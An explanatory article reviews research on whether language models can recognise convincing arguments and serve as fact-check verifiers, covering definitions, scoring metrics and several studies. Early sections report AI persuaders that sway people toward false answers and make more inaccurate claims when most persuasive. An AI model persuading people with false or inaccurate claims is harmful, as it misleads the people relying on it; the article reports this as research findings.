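# Can AI language models recognise convincing arguments, and can they verify claims in fact-checking?

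## How does judging an argument convincing differ from judging a claim true?

A language model, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is an AI system that learns from text and answers in text. People use these models to judge text as well as to write it. A researcher may ask one which of two arguments is more convincing, and a reader who doubts a social media post may ask whether it is true. Developers of fact-checking software also use a model as the *verifier* in a larger system. The verifier takes a claim, usually with some evidence, and returns a *verdict* such as true, false or not enough information.

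A language model that is good at judging whether an argument is convincing may not be good at judging whether a claim is true, and vice versa. This is easy to miss because the model answers both questions equally fluently.

Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on Mill Road. A year later, residents meet to argue over the claim that the road had fewer crashes in the year after the change than in the year before. The police log lists 14 crashes before the change and 9 after, so the claim is true, but nobody at the meeting has seen the log.

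Anna denies the claim. She describes the night a van hit her parked car, names two neighbours who had accidents that spring, and persuades the audience. Three crashes aren't enough to infer the yearly totals, so her argument is weak, and her conclusion is false. Ben also denies the claim. He reads the totals from the council's published table, explains why he trusts it, and answers the objection that it might leave out minor crashes. His argument is good, but it persuades nobody, and its conclusion is false because a clerk had entered the two years' totals in the wrong columns. Carla correctly accepts the claim, but her only argument is that the council would never have paid for the signs otherwise. That argument is weak, and nobody believes her.

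Anna's argument has *persuasiveness*, meaning that it changes what an audience believes. Ben's has *argument quality*, meaning that it is good by stated standards such as logic, relevance and clarity. Carla has only *veracity*, meaning that her claim is true, however badly she defends it. The usual definitions allow Ben's argument to be good even though he reasons from a false premise. Under a definition listed in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, and a published table normally is.

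People can also find an argument convincing when its conclusion is false. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave 123 students two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, and on the last one the model always argued against the student's answer. Students switched to the model's answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. The researchers had picked questions on which the students were unsure, and across their experiments, true answers did have an advantage among people who started out very confident.

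Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that in conversations about British policy, listeners changed their views more when a persuader made more checkable claims. The count of all claims predicted this change better than the count of accurate ones. Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Stronger persuasion may also come with more errors. In the most persuasive AI set-ups in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 29.7% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average, although it is unclear from the data whether the errors helped to persuade or merely came along with the extra claims.

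### What counts as the right answer

Researchers score a model's judgement by comparing it with an answer called the *reference label*. For persuasiveness, the label comes from an audience. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) took its labels from debate.org, a defunct site whose users voted for the more convincing side and recorded their own view before and after each debate. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something else. In both cases the label depends on how particular people responded, so another audience might have given the same text a different label.

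Trained judges normally label argument quality by rating arguments against a written standard. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) set out the standard that much later work uses. It has 15 dimensions under three headings: cogency (whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient), effectiveness (whether the argument persuades its audience) and reasonableness (whether it helps to settle the disagreement). Because this definition of quality includes persuasion, labels for quality and persuasiveness ought to overlap.

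Judging an argument convincing differs in part from judging a claim true. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, took 736 pairs of arguments in which crowd workers had chosen the more convincing one, and compared those choices with quality ratings by three experts. The crowd's choices had a correlation of 0.64 with the experts' ratings of overall quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Leaving ties aside, that means the experts and the crowd favoured the same argument in about 82 pairs out of 100. One pair concerned the proposition that advancing the common good is better than personal pursuit, which no document could show to be true or false. Annotators still preferred an argument that cited Thomas Edison and Martin Luther King to one that rested on the saying that it is better to give than to receive.

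The label for whether a claim is true must come from outside the argument, such as from a record, a measurement, or a fact-checker who has consulted such sources. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, and annotators linked each verdict to evidence on the web. These labels are only as reliable as the documents behind them. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) recommends the labels "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false" because many systems never assess whether the evidence is reliable. A verifier that used the council's table for Mill Road would return "refuted", which is correct according to the table but wrong about the crashes.

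A model's score for predicting which arguments persuade people does not directly measure how well it identifies true claims. In the experiment with GPT-4.5, a model that predicted every student's final answer would score 100% on persuasiveness, but the same predictions would score only 47% as verdicts on which answer is true, slightly worse than a coin toss. If an audience leaned towards true claims, the two scores would rise together, but someone would have to measure that lean separately. Many debate propositions, such as "The electoral college should remain unchanged", have no veracity label to score against.

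### Where the verifier sits in fact-checking

Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into four steps and illustrate them with one example. In a 2020 presidential debate, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back nothing. The first step is to choose this claim for checking, because the public would want to know whether it is true. The second is *evidence retrieval*, a search for documents that bear on the claim. Here the evidence showed a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama from the start of the recovery. Third, the verifier uses the evidence to reach a verdict on the claim, in this case false. Fourth, a written justification explains the verdict to readers. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller pipeline, which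 also searches for earlier fact-checks of the same claim and ends with a complete article.

The verifier thus depends on the evidence retrieved for it, and tests often hide this. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* that most evaluations of language models cover the verdict but neglect the selection of claims and the search for evidence. A content analysis of older literature, cited in *Show Me the Work* (2025), found that only 31% of papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence. When researchers supply the evidence themselves, a high score shows that a model can interpret good evidence, but not whether it would have found any.

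The justification also deserves some suspicion. By Guo and colleagues' criteria, a justification is good if it is readable, plausible and faithful to the system's reasoning, even if the verdict is wrong. A model can therefore defend a wrong verdict convincingly, much as Anna did at the meeting.

### Why people want model verifiers

Professional fact-checkers need several hours, sometimes days, to check a single claim, according to Guo and colleagues. People request far more checks than fact-checkers could complete at that pace. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests for fact-checks that X users sent to two AI assistants, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or more than 6,000 a day. Grok typically replies within seconds. If a person spent just one hour on each request, the work would require about 800 paid staff working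 eight hours a day, seven days a week.

Speed and low cost are worth having only if the verdicts are right, and verdicts are hard to get right when the text is written to persuade. A verifier reads posts by people who want to be believed, and the web pages its search returns are often written by such people too. Guo and colleagues warn that systems which judge a claim by its wording alone fail to catch well-presented misinformation. Struß and colleagues note that the mere presence of numbers gives a claim false credibility with human readers. Models also show signs of being swayed by presentation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that they gave way more often to rebuttals that contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. A verifier that responds to the same features as a human audience would tend to accept the false claims that spread most easily, which are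 the ones people most need it to catch.

### How researchers score a judge

*Accuracy* is the share of a model's answers that match the reference label. It misleads when one label is much more common than the others, as in fact-checkers' archives. Wack and Warren cite figures under which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles carry a verdict of True or Mostly True. In a set of 100 claims with that proportion, 11 are true and 89 are not. A verifier that answers "not true" every time scores 89%. A second verifier that correctly labels 6 of the 11 true claims, but wrongly labels 5 of the other 89 as true, gets 6 + 84 = 90 right. Its accuracy is only one point higher, although it identifies more than half of the true claims and the first verifier identifies none.

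| Measure | Always answers "not true" | Recognises 6 of 11 true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

*Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. The lazy verifier would match 89% of the labels by chance and does match 89%, so its kappa is 0. The working verifier calls 11% of claims true, and 11% are true, so the two would agree by chance on 0.11 × 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.804, of the claims. Its kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1.

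Human raters seldom agree perfectly, which would give a kappa of 1. In Wack and Warren's study, two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into four categories and agreed on 84%, a kappa of 0.76. The annotators of AVeriTeC reached 0.619 on verdicts. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 downloadable models with crowd workers, and the best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached an agreement of 0.493 with them. The AVeriTeC figure concerns the truth of claims and the Llama figure concerns the merits of arguments, so the two don't show that people do better than models.

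*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. A label's F1 is twice its correct uses, divided by the sum of twice its correct uses, its wrong uses and its misses. For "true", the working verifier has 6 correct uses, 5 wrong ones and 5 misses, so F1 is 12 / (12 + 5 + 5) = 0.55. For "not true", it is 168 / (168 + 5 + 5) = 0.94, which makes macro F1 0.74. Struß and colleagues use macro F1 to score verdicts in their 2026 competition. Some papers use the same name for a different formula. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) showed that the two formulas can rank systems differently, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

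None of these measures separates two ways in which a verifier can go wrong. *Discriminability* is how well it tells true claims from false ones. The *decision criterion* is how readily it accepts claims, true or false, with a lower criterion meaning readier acceptance. Suppose a verifier accepts 80 of 100 true claims and 20 of 100 false ones. After all 200 are rewritten more persuasively, it accepts 95 of the true claims and 50 of the false ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 72.5%, but discriminability, by the standard calculation, hardly changes. The verifier now accepts claims more readily, and a stricter threshold could recover most of the lost accuracy. If it had instead accepted 65 true claims and 35 false ones after the rewriting, the criterion would be unchanged, but discriminability would have fallen by more than half, which no change of threshold could repair.

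## Can models tell which side of a debate people found more convincing?

Language models can do better than chance at picking the side of a debate that an audience preferred. In most published tests the margin is modest, and people are not very good at the task either. Rescala and colleagues, who posed the question, tested four models from 2023 on votes from debate.org and concluded that the models performed "on par with humans".

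Rescala and colleagues were concerned with misuse rather than fact-checking. A propagandist could use a model to search existing text for the message most likely to work on people of a certain age, party or religion. To measure directly how well models persuade, researchers have to run a new experiment on people for each new model. As an easier proxy, the team proposed testing whether a model could predict reactions that people had already recorded.

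### The debates and the tasks

On debate.org, two users argued for and against a proposition over several rounds. Other users then answered "Pro", "Con" or "Tie" to say which side was more convincing and which side they had agreed with before and after the debate. Some users had filled in a profile with details such as age, education, income, party and religion, and their stances on 48 "big issues" such as abortion and gun rights.

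Rescala and colleagues selected 833 political debates, with 4,871 votes in total, from a set of 78,376 debates. Each had at least three votes and two complete rounds, and neither debater had written much more than the other. Many titles, such as "A Debate On The Electoral College", left it unclear what "Pro" meant, so the researchers wrote a proposition for every debate. They also cut the final rounds from long debates to fit the model with the smallest input limit, so the models sometimes judged a debate without an ending that the voters had read.

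A smaller set contained 751 votes on debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. Paid crowdworkers in the United States answered the same questions about this set as the models did, providing a human score for comparison.

The models had three tasks. The first was to read a debate and choose the side with the more convincing arguments. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of the voters. The second was to predict a voter's stance before the debate, using only the proposition and the voter's personal details. The third was to predict the voter's stance after the debate, using the debate as well.

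| Who answered | Better debater (833 debates) | Voter's stance before (751 votes) | Voter's stance after (751 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24.91% | 41.56% | 41.24% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.69% | 41.39% | 42.28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.74% | 41.73% | 38.97% |
| GPT-4 | 60.50% | 42.82% | 44.38% |
| The four models combined | 61.94% | 45.91% | 46.86% |
| People | 60.69% (individual voters) | 39.32% (crowdworkers) | 39.86% (crowdworkers) |
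| Classifier trained on voters' traits | not tested | 55.34% | not tested |
| Random guessing | 33.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |

GPT-4 was much better than the other models at naming the better debater. Llama 2 did worse than guessing, although some of its errors may have come from how the researchers read its answers. It never gave the one-word answer they asked for, so they took the first "Pro", "Con" or "Tie" in its text. That rule would wrongly record "Pro" for a reply such as "the Pro side writes well, but Con wins".

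### Testing "on par with humans"

The human score of 60.69% comes from the voters themselves, not from people who took the same test as GPT-4. Rescala and colleagues describe it in their methods as the share of voters who agreed with the majority in their own debate, but in their results as how often one vote agreed with the remaining votes.

The difference matters because the average debate had just under six votes. Under the description in the methods, each voter's own vote counts towards the label used to score them. If six people chose among three answers at random, on average 54% of them would match the most common answer, whereas a model guessing at random would match it only a third of the time. The voters would then have had an advantage, so a tie with them would be a better result for GPT-4 than it seems. Under the other description, the voters had no such advantage, but they and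 GPT-4 were scored against slightly different labels.

Without the score for always giving the most common answer, it is unclear how much of GPT-4's 60.50% depended on reading the debates. It would also have helped to know how accurately the crowdworkers named the better debater. They answered that question too, but Rescala and colleagues do not report their accuracy.

People and models did answer the same questions about voters' stances. GPT-4 scored 3.5 points above the crowdworkers on stances before the debate and 4.5 points above them on stances after it, with overlapping confidence intervals. "On par" is a fair description here, but both scored only five to eleven points above guessing.

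A voter's profile contained more information than either the models or the crowdworkers extracted from it. The researchers trained a conventional classifier, which learns from labelled examples, to predict voters' pre-debate stances from their traits. Its accuracy is 58.25% in the text of the paper and 55.34% in the table. Each figure is in the middle of its own confidence interval, so they may come from two separate runs. Both are well above GPT-4's 42.82%. The classifier had learned from other debate.org voters, while the crowdworkers had only their general impressions of who believes what. One of them reasoned that being a Democrat, white and female all "correlate with being pro-LGBTQ".

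Combining the four models raised accuracy on stances by about three points over GPT-4 alone. Rescala and colleagues suggest this may be because each model has different biases. The combination beat the crowdworkers by a statistically significant margin. But it involved training on labelled votes, so part of the gain may come from learning about debate.org users.

One published figure is probably too high. Mistral's accuracy on stances after the debate is 42.28%, but its confidence interval runs from 32.06% to 38.28%, which excludes the estimate. The likeliest explanation is that the accuracy covers only usable answers, while the interval counts missing ones as wrong. In the full set of debates, Mistral gave a usable answer to 81% of these questions, and 81% of 42.28 is about 34, close to the middle of the interval. On that reading Mistral did hardly better than guessing. (The paper's introduction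 also presents Mistral's and the crowdworkers' scores for stances after the debate as scores for stances before it.)

Even a high score on stances after the debate would not show that a model recognises persuasion. A voter who opposed abortion before reading a debate about it most likely still opposed it afterwards, so a model could do well by working out the voter's original view and ignoring the arguments. Access to the debate made little difference. GPT-4 was 1.6 points more accurate on stances after the debate than on those before it, and GPT-3.5 was 2.8 points less accurate. A better test would score only the voters who changed sides.

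Rescala and colleagues also acknowledge that the voters, who chose to spend their time reading and scoring online debates, probably differ from the American population, let alone the world's. The models may have seen the debates during training. The researchers prompted GPT-4 with 100 excerpts and could not get it to reproduce complete texts, but they accept that this does not rule out earlier exposure. A model might retain some trace of a debate, or of its result, without being able to reproduce the text.

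The study did not check whether the debaters' claims were true. Anyone who cites the result in support of automated fact-checking is adding an inference that Rescala and colleagues did not make.

### Predicting a person's views from their traits

Other researchers have since used the same archive, which runs from October 2007 to September 2018. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) asked which details about a person best help predict that person's opinions. They had nine small open models predict whether each of 5,775 users would agree with a proposition. The models saw the user's demographic details, the user's earlier stances, both, or neither.

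The average macro F1 was 50.5% with no information about the users, 56.0% with demographics, 56.5% with earlier stances and 57.8% with both. The best model, Phi-4, reached 63.5%. Guessing gives about 50% here because the users had only two possible answers. The improvement over guessing is therefore about as small as in Rescala and colleagues' study, although the scores there were lower, at 39% to 44%.

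On politics and religion, most of the improvement came from users' demographics, and their earlier stances added little. On subjects such as cars and travel, a user's earlier stances were much more informative than age or income. Malone and colleagues take this to mean that political and religious beliefs are closely tied to group membership, while tastes are more personal.

An example in their paper shows how a model can overstate the evidence about a user. The user was a 23-year-old agnostic who had disagreed that people are God's main focus and had agreed that humans should rely more on logic than on faith. A model had to predict whether he would agree that the creation of the universe requires a God. It reasonably predicted that he would not, but it based this on his "established atheism", although his profile said he was agnostic.

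People who want to target a message may not need a profile if a model can infer a reader's politics from their writing. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) uses what debate.org users wrote to infer which party they supported. Its data include 3,511 users who had named their party, and the debates cover religion, television and fashion as well as politics.

### Rating the arguments themselves

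Votes on a whole debate are a coarse measure of how convincing each side was, since people may vote for the side they already agree with. More recent studies have asked models to rate or rank individual arguments and speeches, and compared the results with human ratings.

Ocampo and colleagues used 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics. Crowdworkers had compared them in 13,952 pairs and chosen the better one, or a tie, on logic, rhetoric and contribution to resolving the disagreement. Twelve open models then made the same comparisons. To turn the choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength s such that

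probability that i beats j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The arguments are ranked by the strengths that best fit all the choices.

The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the crowdworkers on 52.9% of pairs. Random answers agreed on 35.8%, and answering "A" every time agreed on about 47%, so the model did about six points better than the stronger baseline. Its ranking of the arguments correlated with the crowd's at 0.48. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so the data can't be used to measure how often two people would have agreed, and there is no human score to compare with the model's.

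The kappa of 0.493 that Ocampo and colleagues report for this model is also not comparable with kappas from other studies. The usual formula gives 0 to a judge that always picks the same answer, but in their results that strategy scores between 0.41 and 0.44, and random answers score 0.29. If the Llama model used the three answers in about the same proportions as the crowdworkers, its kappa under the usual formula would be roughly 0.22. The reported scale can be misleading, since Mistral-22B scored about 0.38 even though it tended to choose whichever argument came second and its ranking correlated slightly negatively with the crowd's.

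Models do better when the human labels are better. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, used 631 opening speeches of about 600 words, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. They found pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one rater with a model, and measured the agreement again. Several of the 23 models agreed with the remaining rater about as well as the replaced person had, and Qwen-2.5, with 72 billion parameters, did better. Newer models did not always perform best. OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, did relatively poorly.

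This is the strongest evidence among these studies that a model can replace an individual human rater, but the mix of speeches probably made the task easier. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches. The rest came from older automated systems, including GPT-2 (a weak model from 2019) and programs that combined arguments written by different people. A judge could get much of the ranking right by telling coherent speeches from disjointed ones.

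The stronger models also used the scale differently from people. Qwen and the human raters both gave the expert debaters an average of about 4, but Qwen gave the GPT-2 speeches an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. With a pass mark of 3, the average GPT-2 speech would pass on the human ratings and fail on Qwen's, even though Qwen and the raters broadly agreed on the order. In the terms used for verifiers, Qwen had a stricter decision criterion.

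Sternlicht and colleagues then had five of the best model judges rate speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them above the expert debaters' speeches. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so it is unclear whether an audience would agree. The GPT-4.1 speeches had neat paragraphs and a clear structure, whereas the experts' speeches were transcripts of live recordings, and earlier research had found that model judges favour a polished style.

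### How newer models compare

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes the newest models in these comparisons. It collects 951 critiques of arguments about ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and similar subjects, where there is often no agreed answer. People with expertise in such questions scored each critique from 0 to 1 on criteria such as how central its target was to the argument and how successfully it attacked that target, then gave an overall score.

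Models scored the same critiques. For each pair of critiques of the same argument that a model ranked in the wrong order, it received a penalty equal to the gap between their human scores, so ranking a worthless critique above an excellent one added a larger penalty than swapping two similar ones. The average penalty was 0.173 for random scores, 0.158 for GPT-3.5, 0.152 for a January 2024 version of GPT-4, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.080 for GPT-5. The older models did little better than guessing, while GPT-5's penalty was less than half that of guessing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both date from August 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with stronger models.

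Longer reasoning was not the main source of this progress. When Cooper and colleagues switched on extended reasoning, the penalty fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.1, from 0.090 to 0.086, but rose for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.098 to 0.112. They suspect that developers train extended reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it carries over poorly to philosophical questions.

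One of the worst mistakes in the set shows how a familiar objection can mislead a model. The argument under attack claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique was that premise 1 already contains an "ought". But the premise only reports what Dahlia believes, and the three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. They gave nearly full marks to another critique, that the hidden moral claim is in premise 2. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called it "devastating".

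The ranking of models depends heavily on one person's judgement. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the penalties measure disagreement with her scores. She also rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest model judges, which may have moved some of her scores towards the models' answers. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and these tended to be weak, while the researchers' long critiques were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues point out that a judge could therefore do well by recognising the writing style, without following the argument.

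### Predicting whether an argument changes someone's mind

People can rate an argument highly without changing their view. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct measure from Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The test contained 807 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view, so guessing would be right half the time.

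When given both replies at once, models tended to choose the second regardless of content. The researchers therefore had them score each reply separately from 1 to 10 and compared the scores. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3, reached only 54% to 57% accuracy when given the reply alone, and 59% to 62% when also given the original post.

Labruna and colleagues tried to improve on this by having the models look for six persuasion strategies, one at a time: attacking someone's reputation, distracting from the topic, manipulative wording, oversimplification, justification and calls to action. For each strategy, the model wrote a short analysis and then a score. Choosing the reply with the higher average score was correct for 61% to 63% of pairs. A small neural network trained on 2,746 other pairs to weigh the scores reached 61% to 65%, with the best result, 64.53%, coming from o3's scores.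 The best result without strategy scores was 61.96%, from Gemini 1.5 when it was given the original post, so the gain was about 21 more correct pairs out of 807.

Most of the models were also less accurate on politics than on food, which matters because political claims make up much of what fact-checkers examine. With the trained network, Gemma, a smaller model, scored 69% on food and culture but 60% on economics and politics, while o3 was about equally accurate on all four groups of topics.

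Labruna and colleagues also applied the method to two experiments that had measured persuasion numerically. One was run by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which had reported in 2024 that the scores models gave arguments for persuasiveness did not correlate well with human judgements. People rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Given the first rating, the method predicted the second with a typical error of 0.82 points, compared with 1.44 and 1.55 for two plain prompts. In the other experiment, one person tried to persuade another to give money to charity. The method's typical error in predicting the donation was 4.63, compared with 102 and 152 for the plain prompts.

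Those differences overstate how much the strategies helped, because the new method was trained on hundreds or thousands of earlier outcomes, while the plain prompts used none. The prompted models had an error of more than 100, compared with less than 5 for a trained predictor, which suggests that they lacked information about how much people in the experiment usually gave. For the agreement ratings, a fairer baseline would be to predict that nobody changes their mind, since a reader's first rating is already a good predictor of the second.

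Researchers have continued to run the human experiments that Rescala and colleagues hoped to make less necessary. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models moved people more than real campaign advertisements did. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, which were close together, and then Grok 4. Cooper and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was also a better judge of critiques than Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1. This would be consistent with a link between recognising good arguments and producing persuasive ones, but the two studies have only three models in common, so the same model would come first in both a third of the time by chance.

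## Are models moved by the same features of an argument as people?

Models and people are both more likely to accept a long reply, or one with a link, but they respond differently to new material, confident wording and purely emotional appeals. Rescala and colleagues could not have detected such differences from GPT-4's score of about 60% on debate.org, because a model can pick the side an audience preferred without sharing the audience's reasons.

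In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared models with people on Change My View, the Reddit forum that Labruna and colleagues also used. A reply that changes the poster's view there earns a mark called a delta. Chen and colleagues collected replies that had earned a delta without further discussion and matched each with a random reply to the same post that had not earned one, which gave 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, each played the part of the poster and answered, for every reply separately, whether it had changed their view.

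### How closely models matched the posters

The models were wrong about 41.1% to 46.1% of the replies, and their kappas ran from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. These two ranges carry the same information, because exactly half of the replies had changed a view. If a model answers "yes" to a share q of the replies, the agreement expected by chance is

0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5

whatever q is. Kappa is therefore (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5. GPT-5.5 was right about 58.9% of the replies, and (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178.

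Models with similar error rates made opposite mistakes. GLM-4.7, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B mostly erred by rejecting replies that had worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.5 and Qwen2.5-32B mostly erred by accepting replies that had failed, while MiniMax-M2.5 made both mistakes about equally often.

For three of the models, Chen and colleagues give enough detail to work out discriminability and the decision criterion:

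d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of successful replies the model accepted, F is the share of unsuccessful replies it accepted, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve.

| Model | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
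| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 0.31 | −0.84 |

GLM-4.7 seems too hard to persuade and Gemini too easy, but they were equally poor at telling the two kinds of reply apart. For comparison, a verifier that accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a d' of 1.68.

Chen and colleagues describe this as slight agreement with humans, but each label records only one person's reaction, that of the poster. They did not ask other people to guess how the posters had reacted, so it is unclear whether a human reader would have scored much above 59%. A poster's reaction may depend on values and experiences that the text doesn't mention. Some labels may also be wrong, because a reply that changed the poster's view only after several more exchanges could count as a failure.

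*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) also found deltas hard to predict. The researchers showed Llama 3.1 models part of a discussion and asked how likely the poster was to change their mind. Even when rescaled, the forecasts were slightly less accurate than a baseline that used only the overall success rate.

### Models agree more with one another

Chen and colleagues also measured how well the models agreed with each other. Kappa for pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, so even the lowest agreement between two models was higher than any model's agreement with the posters.

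The lowest figure, for GLM-4.7 and Gemini, understates how similar their judgements were. Gemini accepted about 80% of all replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%, which capped their kappa at about 0.22. Based on the published figures, Gemini accepted roughly 97% of the replies that GLM-4.7 accepted. The two models seem to have ranked the replies similarly, but GLM-4.7 applied a stricter threshold for accepting them.

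Chen and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that models share a way of judging that people lack. That may be right, but the models could also agree because they all had only the same text, while the poster also had a lifetime of opinions. A group of human strangers given that text might likewise agree with one another more than with the poster. Either way, the same answer from several models is not independent evidence, which may be why Rescala and colleagues gained so little by combining four of them.

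### Which features made a difference

Chen and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the posters' decisions and another to the language models' decisions. Each statistical model estimates an odds ratio for each feature, holding the others constant. An odds ratio above 1 means that a reply is more likely to succeed as the feature increases, and one below 1 means that it is less likely. For a reply with an even chance of success, an odds ratio of 1.46 means that the chance rises to 59%, and one of 0.91 means that it falls to 48%.

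| Feature | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply shares fewer words with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (unclear) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists in the reply | 1.06 (unclear) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (unclear) | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
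| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99 (unclear) | 1.16 |

Effects marked "unclear" could be due to chance.

Length was the strongest predictor for both models and people. Longer replies may succeed because they contain more arguments, and some evidence suggests that models respond to the number of arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), 15 of 20 model judges sided more often with the legal advocate who made more arguments, although Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the one who made fewer.

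The clearest difference is that posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that their own post had not, while models were more likely to accept a reply that stayed close to the post. An earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), similarly found that most models chose a paragraph more often the closer it was to the question, though GPT-4 was an exception. However, word overlap is a crude measure of new content, because a reply can make a new argument in the poster's own vocabulary, and a reply full of new words may be off topic.

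Chen and colleagues' abstract also says that models favour formatting, but the odds ratios for posters and models are almost identical. The models' ratio was statistically significant while the posters' just missed significance, probably because eight judgements of every reply made small effects easier to detect in the models.

Chen and colleagues sorted the posts into claims of fact, judgements of value and proposals for policy. The models matched the posters about equally well on all three, so they had no measurable advantage on factual claims, the kind a verifier has to judge.

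### Emotion and credibility

GPT-5.1 labelled each reply by whether it used reasoning, emotional appeals or signs of credibility, such as personal experience or expert sources. Purely emotional replies changed the poster's view 42% of the time, but the models accepted only 24% of them. Replies that combined all three changed the poster's view 57% of the time, and the models accepted 66% of them.

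Only about 60 replies (1%) were purely emotional, so the posters' 42% could easily be off by ten points. These replies also lack an argument, so the gap may have little to do with emotion.

In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) changed how emotional an argument was while keeping the argument itself the same. They started with 250 pairs of arguments in English or German. Each pair contained an emotional and an unemotional argument for the same side. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional one more calmly and the calm one more emotionally. Five people compared the two arguments in the original pair and in three altered versions of it, and the researchers recorded whether the preferred argument changed.

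Emotion made no difference to people's preference in 54% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the source of the arguments. In parliamentary debates, it helped more often than it hurt, by about eight percentage points. In a set of German arguments on questions that call for factual evidence, such as whether sharks can get cancer, it hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%.

Overall, the 11 models responded much like the people. Most models kept the same preference in more than half of the comparisons, and for all but one, emotion helped more often than it hurt. This fits the idea that the models in Chen and colleagues' study rejected purely emotional replies because they contained little reasoning.

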